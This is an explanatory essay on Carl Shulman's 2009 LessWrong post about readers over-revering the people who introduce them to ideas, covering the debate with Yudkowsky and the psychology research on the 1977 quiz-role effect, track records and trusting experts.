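# Carl Shulman's "Don't Revere the Bearer of Good Info" and Misplaced Authority

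## What does the post argue, and how did Yudkowsky answer it?

*Don't Revere The Bearer Of Good Info* is a short essay on why readers think too highly of the people who introduce them to good ideas. Carl Shulman, a Canadian-American researcher, published it in March 2009 on LessWrong, a weeks-old site for discussing how to reason well. The essay's main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence (AI) whom some readers have mistaken for its author. Yudkowsky had just moved to LessWrong after more than two years of writing for Overcoming Bias, a blog where the economist Robin Hanson was the other main contributor. His essays from both sites, on reasoning, philosophy and AI, are known as the Sequences.

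Shulman was a sympathetic critic. The EA Forum's 2021 biographical entry *Carl Shulman* lists among his former posts a research fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In the comments under his essay, Shulman strongly endorsed introducing newcomers to these subjects and said he was writing about how to manage "some of the drawbacks of success".

The essay and the comments under it draw on four ideas from psychology. The fundamental attribution error is explaining what people do by their character or ability and giving too little weight to their situation. For example, customers tend to think a curt cashier is a rude person, and few consider that she may be ten hours into a shift. The affect heuristic is the habit of letting a general good or bad feeling about something determine specific judgements about it, so a person who dislikes nuclear power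 will tend to rate it as both more dangerous and less useful. In the halo effect, one good quality in a person makes others think more highly of that person's unrelated qualities. Shulman does not use the term, but a commenter did, asking whether the point was that Yudkowsky's insight into biases should count for little when he recommends a film. An affective death spiral is Yudkowsky's own term for praise that makes further praise seem justified, so that esteem keeps growing. Shulman presented his essay as a follow-up to two of Yudkowsky's pieces on cults and applied their warnings to Yudkowsky's own readers.

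### Why readers overrate a messenger

Shulman starts from a 1977 experiment in which onlookers rated quiz questioners as more knowledgeable than contestants, even though they knew the roles were assigned at random. He sees the same arrangement wherever someone teaches. Students deal with a teacher only on the teacher's subject, and bloggers can avoid subjects they know little about. Suppose a blogger knows ten subjects out of a hundred well and posts only on those ten. A reader new to them sees only good posts and will overestimate the blogger's knowledge of the other ninety, because the reader mistakes the effect of topic choice for broad knowledge.

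A reader who admires the messenger (anyone who passes on or explains an idea, whether or not they originated it) then judges the messenger's next claim more favorably and finds more to admire in it. Shulman calls the result reverence, meaning esteem that exceeds the evidence and makes the person's other claims harder to question. As an example, he says that devotion to the biologist Richard Dawkins on Dawkins's own web forum could get "a bit extreme".

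Shulman thought the danger was "particularly great" with Yudkowsky, partly because of his writing style and partly because his posts often didn't mention earlier work. Many readers of Overcoming Bias had first learned there about the compatibilist account of free will (the view that people can act freely even if physical causes determine everything they do), utility functions (which rank outcomes by how much an agent wants them) and the standard list of cognitive biases. Philosophers, economists and psychologists had written about these ideas for decades. A newcomer who finds no reference to that work cannot tell whether Yudkowsky reported an idea, reinvented it or was the first to have it, and will be inclined to credit him with discovering it.

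### What a good summary leaves out

Shulman also worries that a well-written summary of a field can leave readers unaware of how much they don't know, even if they don't admire its author. He imagines somebody whose only political reading is *National Review*, an American conservative magazine, or only *The Nation*, its counterpart on the left. That person would learn a great deal, including a fair amount about the other party, and would score well on political scientists' surveys. Somebody who had read nothing might doubt that the other side consists of "Evil Mutants" with no reasons for their views, and might go looking for those reasons. But the magazine's regular reader has already been given reasons that are plausible enough to stop them from looking further and too weak to persuade anyone. Shulman therefore advises readers to beware of any speaker's account of the speaker's opponents.

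Shulman thinks academic writers slant their work on purpose less often than partisan magazines do, but he gives one example. Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist and popular essayist, had attacked the work of Arthur Jensen, a psychologist who argued that genes explain part of the gap in average IQ between racial groups. According to Shulman, top philosophers of science copied Gould's citations and misrepresentations of Jensen without having read Jensen or his leading scientific opponents, James Flynn and Richard Nisbett, whose treatments Shulman calls more scrupulous. He makes the charge in one sentence and does not name the philosophers, so it illustrates his point more than it proves it. Flynn and Nisbett disagreed with Jensen, but a reader could have got a fair account of him from them, so readers need not turn to a writer on the other side to correct a slanted summary.

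Usually nobody is at fault. Authors with limited space say more about the view they are advancing than about the views they reject, which they often know less well, so they leave things out. Readers who read nothing else will underrate the rejected views, even when every sentence they read is true.

### Predecessors and remedies

Shulman named people who had reached Yudkowsky's ideas earlier or separately, to show that the ideas were less unusual than they looked. The closest was Gary Drescher, an AI researcher whose May 2006 book covered much of the same ground on quantum mechanics, timeless physics (the idea that time is not a basic feature of the universe) and Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a highly reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would take just that box and leave a smaller, visible sum behind. On metaethics, the study of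 what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true, Shulman classed Yudkowsky as an irrealist, someone who denies that rightness and wrongness are intrinsic properties of actions. He thought that modern philosophers such as Don Loeb and Joshua Greene would find the position very familiar, and that it was not far from David Hume's in the eighteenth century.

Shulman did not think Yudkowsky was a special case. Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. Shulman also discussed the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had become known for the simulation argument, which concerns the probability that we are living in a computer simulation. The roboticist Hans Moravec had proposed a version long before, and Shulman allowed that Bostrom might have absorbed it from Moravec's book and forgotten, or picked it up from people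 who had read the book.

These cases of independent discovery are stronger evidence against a writer's uniqueness than against his ability. People don't think less of Darwin as a naturalist because Wallace also discovered natural selection, and a person who works out a good idea alone has shown more talent than one who looked it up. A reader who hears of Drescher stops believing that only Yudkowsky could have written such things. Shulman later conceded that perhaps he should not have covered relayed ideas and independent discoveries in the same post.

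To counter hero-worship, Shulman recommended independent treatments of the same ideas and asked LessWrong's authors to look for predecessors and acknowledge them. To counter one-sided summaries, he recommended reading the major rival views in their proponents' own words or, better still, neutral textbooks. Readers need both kinds of source. Drescher's book may convince readers that Yudkowsky isn't unique, but Drescher agrees with him on so much that they would learn little about the case against their shared views.

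For that purpose Shulman suggested David Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind*, as the best argument against the reductionism common on LessWrong, David Cutler's *Your Money or Your Life*, on how much health medical spending buys on average, and the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, for almost any philosophical topic. He also linked to an article defending theism against the problem of evil on the grounds that God would create every world worth creating, so a far from perfect world is weak evidence against God. One commenter read it and called it ingenious, but rejected it because worlds in which God visibly intervenes should vastly outnumber worlds that run on strict laws, so on this theory it would be odd for us to find ourselves in a lawful one. As Shulman intended, the commenter now had a reason for the old opinion that did not come from Yudkowsky.

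The advice to read neutral textbooks was hard to follow in 2009, because a newcomer to LessWrong had few other sources on practical rationality to check it against. When a commenter asked what else existed on the subject, Yudkowsky pointed to Robyn Dawes's *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*, which he said he quoted whenever he borrowed from it. Another participant knew of no general textbook or guide, only scattered advice from psychologists on the particular biases they studied.

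### The exchange in the comments

Yudkowsky accepted Shulman's conclusion but disputed his examples. He wrote that Drescher's progress had amazed him so much that, after reading the introduction to Drescher's book, he put it aside until he had finished his own posts on free will, to keep their work independent. But he thought it unfair to treat Drescher as a sample of what ordinary philosophers can do, because Drescher came from AI and the remarks on the back of his book suggested that philosophers had found it startling and new. "Drescher is not alternative mainstream philosophy," Yudkowsky wrote. "Drescher is alternative Yudkowsky." Shulman replied that he had never offered Drescher as typical. His example of mainstream philosophy was compatibilism, in the form associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He had cited Drescher to show that even exceptionally good independent work is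 "not quite unique", which helps to stop a spiral of praise.

Yudkowsky denied that his metaethics matched Greene's. He was uncomfortable with the label "moral irrealist", and he inferred from the title of Greene's dissertation, *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth About Morality*, that Greene's interpretation differed from his. Shulman answered that the title is misleading, because Greene thinks the truth is harmless and that people recoil from it only because they wrongly suppose that without moral properties they would have to start robbing and murdering. Another commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that the views differ, noting that Greene does not stress, as Yudkowsky does, that people can be mistaken about what their own morality requires. Shulman granted a difference of emphasis but saw no major disagreement. Yudkowsky may well have been right that his view was distinct, but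 the title was weak evidence for it. He did say that he had moved Greene up his reading list.

The dispute about Bostrom ended sooner. Yudkowsky doubted that Bostrom had ever claimed to have invented the simulation argument, and expected him to credit Moravec willingly. Shulman reported that Bostrom had not known about Moravec's version until someone told him, and that he now credited Moravec on his website.

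Yudkowsky and Shulman disagreed most sharply about philosophy as a whole. Yudkowsky said he seldom sent readers to conventional philosophy because the field is bad at separating good ideas from bad ones, and he saw little point in recommending writers who could not filter their ideas or state them simply. Shulman called this "an authorial point of view". An author who cites none of a literature may have studied it and found it worthless, or may never have read it, and readers cannot tell which. Shulman therefore proposed a spot check, in which readers pick some of the author's claims at random, read the leading rival views, and see whether those really are weak.

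Yudkowsky was not alone in his low opinion of the field. A later LessWrong essay, *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*, complains that philosophy publishing favours established positions, so that a paper on an old puzzle about the definition of knowledge is easier to publish than one on keeping a superintelligent machine's goals stable. Chalmers himself, in remarks reproduced on The Inexact Sciences, thought it "perfectly healthy" for people on the forum to mostly ignore professional philosophy, though he wanted professional philosophers to benefit from any good ideas from the forum. But none of this answers Shulman, because even if Yudkowsky had judged the field correctly, his readers could not know that without looking at some of it.

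A harder problem for the spot check is that a beginner who samples rival views can discover that they exist but may still be a poor judge of which is stronger. This came up when readers compared Yudkowsky with J. Storrs Hall, who wrote the popular book *Beyond AI*, and found a large overlap. Yudkowsky said he saw far more difference between his work and other people's than some of his readers did. One commenter thought this was inevitable, since people who half understand a subject will read two treatments of it the same way. Shulman agreed that Hall's original ideas about powerful intelligences were badly wrong, and that casual readers might miss those errors or forgive them because the chapters on standard material were sound.

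Yudkowsky also defended his habits, saying that he usually tried to acknowledge when he knew he was only passing on other people's ideas, and that he thought Shulman was reading too much into similarities that hid important differences. But he admitted that he occasionally noticed the problem himself, and that his response, writing posts that told people to read more textbooks, was probably not enough. He promised to hold any definitive version of the essays to a higher standard.

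A commenter raised a different objection, in defense of explainers in general. Shulman seemed to assume that an idea stays the same however it is expressed, which the commenter said is false in programming and in practical psychology. The commenter argued that someone who puts a point better than its originator must know something the originator doesn't, and deserves substantial credit. Another participant recalled that the physicist Richard Feynman took his failure to explain a theorem to first-year students as a sign that he had not fully understood it. Clear explanation is evidence that the explainer understands the subject, but Shulman was worried about how readers treat everything else the explainer believes. A third commenter offered a workable answer, suggesting that readers appreciate the communication but keep that appreciation separate from their opinions of the information and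 the communicator.

### Muehlhauser's list

Luke Muehlhauser took up the question of predecessors at greater length in September 2012, in *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*. He then ran the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He worried that because the Sequences had few citations, readers would think LessWrong's views more parochial than they were, think Yudkowsky more original than he was, and struggle to find the related academic work. So he supplied references, grouped by how likely a reader was to have missed the connection.

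Some precedents were easy to find. Any good textbook covers most of what Yudkowsky wrote about evolution, and the posts on bias follow the research tradition of Daniel Kahneman. The free will posts use unusual material, such as Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation, but arrive at standard compatibilism. The most striking precedent is for timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its own decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Muehlhauser found that the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had published a similar theory from 2003 onwards. Both men draw a problem's causes as a graph, add a node for the agent's decision process, and pick the value of that node with the highest expected utility. A commenter who knew both theories replied that Spohn had tried and failed to justify cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's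 dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Spohn lacked the idea that two players running the same algorithm will reach the same output.

Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky's metaethics was closest to that of Frank Jackson and Peter Railton, who hold that there are moral facts, whereas Shulman had chosen Loeb and Greene, who deny it. Two well-read admirers had placed the same theory on opposite sides of the field's main divide, which lends some support to Yudkowsky's complaint about loose resemblances. Yudkowsky repeated the complaint under Muehlhauser's post. He argued that philosophy is so varied that one can find a conclusion resembling almost anything, while the substance lies in the motivation, the argument and the exact form of the result. He was reacting in part to a reader who had tweeted that the Sequences were mostly not original,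 and he said he had yet to meet anyone who overrated their originality. Muehlhauser said he met such people all the time.

Muehlhauser then added a line to the post saying that most of the content was probably original. His list cannot show how much of it was original. When asked whether he had searched for parts of the Sequences without a precedent, he said he had not looked very hard and had listed works he already knew.

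The post changed how some people regarded Yudkowsky. One commenter, who had never read the Sequences, said they were now much less likely to start and thought less of his work. Another replied that the same material was available in a few hundred impenetrable scholarly books across five or ten disciplines, but that the first commenter was never going to read those.

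## Do people really overrate whoever asks the questions?

Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz ran the 1977 quiz study on which Shulman built his account of reverence. They paired university students and randomly made one the questioner and the other the contestant. The questioner wrote ten challenging general knowledge questions, asked the contestant each one, and said after each answer whether it was right. Contestants answered four of the ten correctly on average. Both students then rated their own and their partner's general knowledge relative to their peers.

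In the 24 pairs where the questioner wrote the questions, contestants rated themselves well below average and their questioners well above it. The questioners rated both people as average, apparently because they knew how the role had helped them. Contestants rated the questioner's knowledge lower in a control version, where the questioner read out questions somebody else had written. In a second experiment, observers watched the researchers' accomplices re-enact both versions. When the questioner had supposedly written the questions, observers judged the contestant average and the questioner exceptional. Ross and his colleagues concluded that contestants and observers had not allowed enough for the roles. That same year, Ross named the general tendency the fundamental attribution error.

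### Why the role matters so much

Suppose there are 1,000 obscure facts, and Ann and Ben each know a random 200 of them. Ann asks Ben ten questions drawn from her 200, so she knows all ten answers. Ben has a one in five chance of knowing each answer, so he can expect to get two right. An onlooker sees that Ann knows ten answers and Ben knows about two. If they swap roles, Ben knows all ten answers and Ann can expect to get two right, although what they each know hasn't changed.

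Ben's score of two out of ten is a fair measure of his knowledge, since he knows about a fifth of the facts. Ann's ten out of ten shows only that she knows at least ten facts, and she would have looked just as good if she had known 50 of the thousand, or 900. The onlooker's own ignorance adds to the effect. An onlooker who also knows a random 200 of the facts could answer about two of Ann's questions, so Ben will seem about as well informed as the onlooker, and Ann far better informed. The observers in 1977 rated the pairs this way.

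The example treats all facts as equally obscure, but someone who can think up ten hard questions may well know more than someone who can manage only easy ones. Russell's master's thesis, *The Correspondence Bias* (1992), found a hint of this in the original results. Women had written harder questions than men and received fewer correct answers, and the gap in ratings was larger for them. Raters may therefore have been responding partly to the questions, not only to the role.

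### Varying who wrote the questions

Russell tested this by showing each of 100 psychology students at Massey University in New Zealand one of four videos of a quiz between two women. The ten questions were the same in every video. In two videos the questioner appeared to write the questions herself in ten minutes, and in the other two the experimenter handed them to her. The contestant answered either four or six correctly. Students then rated both women's general knowledge from 0 to 100, compared with the average first-year student at their university.

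| Who wrote the questions | Contestant's score | Questioner's mean rating | Contestant's mean rating | Gap | Students rating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioner | 4 of 10 | 66.7 | 45.2 | 21.5 | 24 |
| Questioner | 6 of 10 | 75.2 | 61.0 | 14.2 | 24 |
| Experimenter | 4 of 10 | 49.6 | 37.1 | 12.5 | 14 |
| Experimenter | 6 of 10 | 54.7 | 55.5 | −0.8 | 19 |

The students noticed who had written the questions. When the questioner only read out the experimenter's questions, the students rated her about average, and many said they had nothing to judge her by. Of the 19 students who declined to rate one or both women, 17 had watched a video in which the experimenter supplied the questions.

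The contestant's rating followed her score. Russell suggests that students used to a 50 per cent pass mark saw four out of ten as a fail. That would explain the gap of 12.5 points in the third row, where students rated the questioner as average and the contestant lower. Some of the low ratings that contestants gave themselves in 1977 may have the same cause.

But the pass mark cannot explain the gap in the second row, where the contestant had passed and students still rated the questioner 14 points higher. The difficulty of the questions does not explain it well either. Questions look easier when the contestant answers more of them, which should lower the questioner's rating, but that rating was higher than in the first row.

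Russell also asked the students for their reasons. Of the 50 who had watched the questioner write her own questions, 27 thought the quiz was useful for judging her, mostly because the questions were hard or covered many topics. Ten of the other 23 objected that the questions came from her own knowledge and that most people could produce ten hard ones. The objection is right, but seeing the flaw reduced the quiz's influence on the students' ratings without removing it. Students who called the quiz useless for judging her still gave her an average of 59 when the contestant got four questions right and 70.5 when the contestant got six, compared with 76 and 78 from those who thought it useful.

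Some of these students may have just been trying to oblige the experimenter. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had argued that people in experiments assume nobody would give them worthless information, so they look for a way to use it. Russell tried to reduce that pressure by telling students they could refuse any question, but doubted that this fully worked.

It also matters when people learn where the questions came from. In a 1985 experiment that Russell describes, Davies found that participants who knew before the quiz that the experimenter had supplied the questions did not overrate the questioner. Those who found out afterwards still did, but by less. Hui and Ip found in 1989 that telling people afterwards made no difference. Telling them that the contestant had beaten the questioner in a later written quiz did narrow the gap between their ratings of the two. This is a problem for one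 of Shulman's remedies, because a reader who learns about Yudkowsky's predecessors after two years of reading him is like the participants who found out after the quiz. Comparing people on questions that neither of them chose seems to work better.

### Politeness or sound reasoning?

In *Social roles, social norms, and self-presentation in the quiz effect*, Gibbins and Walker (1996) proposed that contestants follow a norm of modesty. Someone who has just missed six questions in front of a partner may praise the partner out of good manners. In their Australian study, the usual gap appeared when questioners and contestants rated past behaviour. It disappeared when they predicted how people would perform in a future quiz, although anyone who really believed the questioner knew more should have expected her to do better.

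Modesty explains the observers' behaviour less well, since they have no performance of their own to be modest about. A blog's readers are more like observers than contestants. Even so, the result on predictions counts against Shulman. He feared that readers would expect too much of a messenger's next claim, and a prediction is closer to that kind of expectation than a rating of past behaviour is.

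Drew Walker (not the Walker of the modesty study), Christenfeld and Vul (2019) asked in *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist* whether observers ignore the roles, or allow for them but misjudge how much they matter. Across five studies, they concluded that observers do allow for the roles and are "surprisingly well calibrated" to their influence. They published the studies as a conference abstract without ratings or sample sizes, so the results are hard to compare with Russell's figures.

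The 1977 observers cannot have been perfectly calibrated. Chance assigned the roles, so questioners and contestants were equally knowledgeable on average, and accurate ratings of many pairs would give both groups the same average. A consistent gap means that people are getting something wrong. If Walker and colleagues are right, people underestimate the questioner's advantage but reason soundly from that estimate. That would be good news for Shulman's project, because it is easier to tell people how large an advantage is than to change how they think.

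Walker had already defended people's judgement on broader grounds. Walker, Smith and Vul (2015), in *The “Fundamental Attribution Error” is rational in an uncertain world*, imagine a visitor who puts money in a museum's donation jar while a member of staff looks on. Many psychologists had reasoned that if the staff member's presence explains the gift, the gift reveals nothing about the visitor's generosity. This follows only if being watched would make everyone pay. Let *s* stand for the pressure of the situation, *d* for the visitor's generosity and *a* for the probability of a donation. Then

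log(*a* / (1 − *a*)) = *s* + *d*

When *d* is 1 and there is no pressure, the visitor gives 73 per cent of the time. Pressure of 1.5 raises that to 92 per cent. An observer who sees a gift can estimate *d* with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. If the observer initially expects visitors' *d* to average 0, the best estimate after a gift that nobody encouraged is 0.39. It is 0.08 after a gift under heavy pressure to give (*s* = 3), and 0.75 after a gift made despite equally heavy pressure not to (*s* = −3). Pressure to give therefore weakens the inference about the person but doesn't eliminate it.

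Walker and his colleagues applied the model to a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, whose participants read an essay for or against Fidel Castro. Readers thought the writer believed the essay even when they knew that an instructor had assigned the position. On the probabilistic account, this inference is reasonable because not everyone complies with an assignment. In a separate study, fewer than 70 per cent of students complied when asked to write in support of a controversial school policy. The model produced the same pattern as Jones and Harris's readers, but Walker and his colleagues had to choose its settings themselves because the 1967 experiment hadn't measured how compelling readers thought the instruction was.

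The model also fits a result that the fundamental attribution error does not predict. In 1982 George Quattrone told readers what a writer already thought about legalising marijuana, and they still inferred that outside pressure had shaped the essay. *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022) extended the model to 1971 experiments in which essays could be weak or strong.

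All of these experiments concern attitudes, and the argument applies poorly to the quiz. A fierce opponent of Castro might refuse to write in his favor, so even an assigned essay is slight evidence of what its writer thinks. But a questioner who writes her own ten questions will know the answers whether she is learned or ignorant, so by Bayes' rule, knowing them should not change anyone's estimate of her knowledge. Only the difficulty and range of the questions can change that estimate.

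### From a quiz to a blog

Bloggers who have written about cognitive biases for years probably know more about them than most of their readers, so a reader who ranks them higher on that subject is usually right. The raters in 1977 didn't have this reason to rank the questioners higher, because the questioners were assigned their role at random.

On the other hand, a blogger has far more control over what others see than Russell's questioner, who had ten minutes to come up with her questions. A blogger can take months over a subject, look things up before posting and quietly drop a draft that isn't working. The quiz's observers also knew the rules, including who had written the questions, whereas a blog's readers aren't told which subjects its author avoided. So even if people reason well about an advantage they have been shown, they may badly underestimate a hidden one.

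Funder, a psychologist, objected in 1987 to treating laboratory errors as proof that people judge each other badly, though he called errors an indispensable tool for studying judgement. Outside the laboratory, people can put off judging someone or find out more about them. A blog's readers can do either, and Shulman was urging them to find out more.

Shulman's boldest claim was that esteem spreads from one subject to others. Sumpton and Gregson tested something close to this in 1981. According to Russell, their participants rated the questioner's general knowledge above the contestant's, as usual, but rated the two almost the same on areas the quiz had not covered. Sumpton and Gregson took this as a sign that the original finding was an artefact of the experiment. It is the most damaging result in this literature for Shulman's claim, because people who overrated the questioner's general knowledge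 gave her almost no extra credit in fields where they had not seen her perform.

These experiments are still a mild test of Shulman's worry. Participants heard a stranger ask ten trivia questions, which gave them little to admire, while Shulman was describing readers who had followed a writer for years. Knowing the capitals of Africa also has no obvious bearing on opera, and participants treated the two kinds of knowledge as separate. The questioners never claimed to have a method, whereas Yudkowsky wrote about how to think. That bears on every subject, so a reader who trusts his method has at least some reason to trust his conclusions about physics or ethics.

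## When does being right before earn someone more trust?

The commenter who asked about film recommendations under *Don't Revere The Bearer Of Good Info* also raised a serious objection to it. The commenter argued that readers should put more trust in an author who is usually right, so if Yudkowsky's earlier posts were good, they have a reason to expect the next one to be good too. The commenter took Shulman to be saying only that people shouldn't increase their trust in such an author too much, and Shulman replied simply, "Right."

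Both therefore accepted that a person's track record of right and wrong claims matters, but they did not discuss how much extra trust a good record earns, or on which subjects.

### Explaining, originating and forecasting

A writer can explain a known result correctly by understanding it or just looking it up. Someone with an original idea has no textbook to check it against, and a forecaster has to commit to an answer before anyone knows it. People can be much better at one of these tasks than at the others. Shulman, for example, preferred J. Storrs Hall's summaries to Hall's original ideas.

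Some invented numbers show how much more a good forecast can reveal than a good explanation. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an author has exceptional original judgement, and that otherwise the author is an ordinary good explainer. Exceptional authors explain a textbook idea correctly 90 per cent of the time, and ordinary ones 80 per cent. When the author gets one right, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the author is exceptional at

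(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The estimate hardly moves, because ordinary explainers usually succeed too. Now suppose that the author had instead made a surprising prediction that came true. Exceptional authors manage this 60 per cent of the time and ordinary ones 20 per cent, so the estimate rises to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

Exceptional authors get predictions right less often than explanations. But they are three times as likely as ordinary authors to get a prediction right, and only 1.125 times as likely to get an explanation right. That ratio determines how much a correct answer should raise the estimate that an author is exceptional.

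A long-time reader who has seen ten good explanations may want to count them all. Raising 1.125 to the tenth power gives about 3.2, which would put the estimate at 76 per cent, slightly higher than the successful prediction did.

| What the reader has seen | Chance that the author is exceptional | Chance that the author's next surprising prediction is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
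| One correct explanation | 53% | 41% |
| One correct surprising prediction | 75% | 50% |
| Ten correct explanations, counted as independent | 76% | 51% |

The last row contains a mistake. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, for each kind of author, getting one explanation right doesn't make the next more likely to be right. In practice, an author who explains one textbook idea well will probably explain the next one well too. In the extreme case, 80 per cent of ordinary explainers have studied the textbook and get everything right, and the other 20 per cent get everything wrong. For exceptional authors, the split is 90 to 10. The first good explanation then shows that the author has studied, the other nine add nothing, and the estimate stays at 53 per cent. Real authors fall between this extreme and the case where multiplying is valid.

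The evidence is weaker still when authors choose their own topics. If both kinds of author publish only explanations they have checked, all will have perfect records, and ten successes should leave the reader's estimate at 50 per cent. The questioner in the quiz study also chose the topics.

Authors can also be selective about which forecasts they mention. In this example, exceptional authors get 40 per cent of their surprising predictions wrong, and ordinary authors get 80 per cent wrong. If an author made three unrelated predictions of this kind and only one came true, the estimated chance that the author is exceptional should fall to 43 per cent, lower than before the predictions. A reader who heard only about the success would put it at 75 per cent.

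Even an honest estimate of 75 per cent gives the author's next surprising prediction only an even chance of being right, and that assumes original judgement is a single ability that works equally well on every subject. Huang, in *Track Records*, gives the example of a financial analyst whose record on the energy sector might be some evidence of how reliable their renewable energy forecasts are. The same record would be much weaker evidence about the analyst's views on consciousness, a far more distant subject.

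### Argument and authority

Yudkowsky's own advice was to rely on the speaker as little as possible. In a 2007 essay on how argument "screens off" authority, he imagined a man who hears surprising claims about rocks from a famous geologist and from a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. If neither gives an argument, the man is right to find the geologist far more believable. But if both give equally good technical arguments, and the man can follow them and finds that the references check out, the geologist has a minor advantage at best.

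Yudkowsky explained this with a causal chain. When a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, and somebody who already has the arguments learns nothing more from the belief:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

He compared this to a sprinkler that sometimes runs at night. Knowing that it is night gives someone some reason to expect a slippery pavement, but adds nothing if they already know that the sprinkler is on.

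Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions. A good authority is more likely to know of any evidence against a claim, and some steps in an argument depend on intuitions that take decades to acquire. He thought the same statement about probability deserved slightly more weight from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who had fifty more years of experience, than from himself. But he added that "algebra trumps authority", and gave the example of a small error he had found in one of Jaynes's books.

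A commenter on Shulman's post applied the same reasoning to Yudkowsky. The commenter said that readers have to trust Yudkowsky to report research honestly, but that he argues for something in most of his posts, and that a reader who accepts an argument on trust has failed to understand it.

This is good advice for anyone who can judge the argument, but newcomers often can't. One commenter on the 2007 essay pointed out that full technical cases are rare, and that the arguments people present are often a small part of what convinced them. Another gave the example of global warming, which involves so many observations that an amateur will do even worse trying to check the evidence than trying to work out whom to trust.

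### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked whether someone who knows little about a subject can have good reasons to believe one expert over another. He defined an expert as someone who has substantially more true beliefs about a subject than most people and can use them to answer new questions. He distinguished experts from reputational experts, whom people widely believe to be experts, rightly or wrongly. In these terms, Shulman feared that Yudkowsky was becoming a reputational expert on too many subjects.

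Goldman's novice has no opinions on the subject that are worth using to settle the dispute, so Goldman looked for evidence about the experts themselves, such as their qualifications and track records. Similarly, a juror who hears two witnesses disagree about a crime can find out whether each was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. The alternative is for novices to assess the issue themselves, which *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls extremely unpromising because experts are better trained. If that is right, Yudkowsky's advice to judge the argument works only for readers who are willing to learn the subject first.

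Novices might also count how many experts are on each side. Goldman warned against this, on the principle that people who merely repeat someone else's opinion add no support to it. By that principle, a thousand readers who believe something because Yudkowsky wrote it count no more than Yudkowsky alone. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle does not always hold. A follower who would have noticed and rejected a bad argument does add some support. To judge how much support the thousand readers add, a novice would need to know how often they reject what Yudkowsky writes.

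The main objection to Goldman's use of track records is that novices can seldom see them and usually can't judge them. Most of what a scientist has believed never appears in print, and someone who knows no chemistry can't tell which of a chemist's past claims were correct. Forecasts are an exception when novices can check whether they came true.

Huang objects that track records can mislead people even when they are complete, accurate and public. She simulated a community of scientists trying to work out how often a coin lands heads. They consider six possible answers, from never to always in steps of 20 percentage points. In every round, each scientist tosses the coin once and revises their beliefs, some more erratically than others. They can all see how accurate everyone's past predictions have been.

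In the first version of the model, the scientists rank one another but form their beliefs from their own tosses. In the second, they also take into account the average belief of the best performers. The choosiest scientists consult only the top 5 per cent, and the least choosy consult the top half. Consulting others made the community less accurate. It also made the community worse at recognising its real experts, because the scientists consulted most were less reliably the ones with accurate beliefs. Huang attributes this to the community settling too early on the opinions of a few people.

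Her scientists hear one another's conclusions but never the tosses behind them, so they cannot replace authority with argument, as Yudkowsky recommended. The result also concerns people who copy one another while still gathering evidence, so it is less of a problem for an outsider who looks up the record of somebody who worked alone. The scientists in the first version worked alone, and their rankings were a better guide to who was accurate. A track record therefore becomes harder to interpret once an author's admirers and colleagues start to share the author's opinions.

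### Obscure writers and clear ones

Some authors gain a following without any record of being right. In *The Guru Effect*, the cognitive scientist Sperber (2010) argues that readers of intellectual gurus too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". Readers who trust an author as an authority expect depth, so they assume that a baffling sentence means something important. In a group of admirers, each person can also treat the others' admiration as evidence of depth, and Sperber thinks the group's admiration may then keep growing.

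Hard writing is sometimes deep, which is a problem for this account. A student who cannot follow a page of quantum mechanics is right to trust that it makes sense and to keep working at it. A commenter on Shulman's post described treating Yudkowsky similarly, saying that readers who trust him to be interesting will put more effort into an article that seems unrewarding at first. That effort may well be worthwhile. Sperber describes how readers come to admire an empty text, but they still have to find out whether a difficult text is empty.

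Yudkowsky is also a poor example of Sperber's guru, since his admirers mostly praised him for being easy to follow. One said his explanations of determinism and quantum mechanics made the answers feel so obvious that it was hard to see how they could be different. The same reader was grateful to Shulman for mentioning Gary Drescher, and added, "I hate single-sourcing knowledge." Unlike obscure writing, clear writing can lead readers to think an argument is correct when it is only easy to follow.

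### Admiration and agreement

Yudkowsky was already writing against hero-worship before LessWrong existed. *The Litany Against Gurus*, a short poem from December 2007, is spoken by a teacher who tells a student to learn from him, envy him, rival him and then surpass him. It ends, "I was never your city, / Just a stretch of your road."

A commenter named Carl, possibly Shulman, asked Yudkowsky to name three people who had surpassed him in particular areas of rationality. Yudkowsky named nine, including the mathematician John von Neumann, who he said was "probably brighter than I am". Carl objected that six of the nine were dead and could not compete with Yudkowsky for authority, and that Yudkowsky had praised Daniel Kahneman for knowing about biases without saying whether Kahneman had overcome any. Yudkowsky answered that he acknowledged no superior in his own specialty but would expect to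 have many outside it. Shulman's readers could use that answer to decide where to trust Yudkowsky less. It doesn't help them within his specialty, where he rates himself highest and they have the most trouble checking his work.

Not everyone wants to surpass the people they follow. An engineer with 35 years' experience, commenting on a later rerun of *The Litany Against Gurus*, described happily following people who were better at strategy and at organising others. That is sensible at work, where a group usually achieves more than a person alone, and an engineer can carry out a manager's plan without believing it is the best one.

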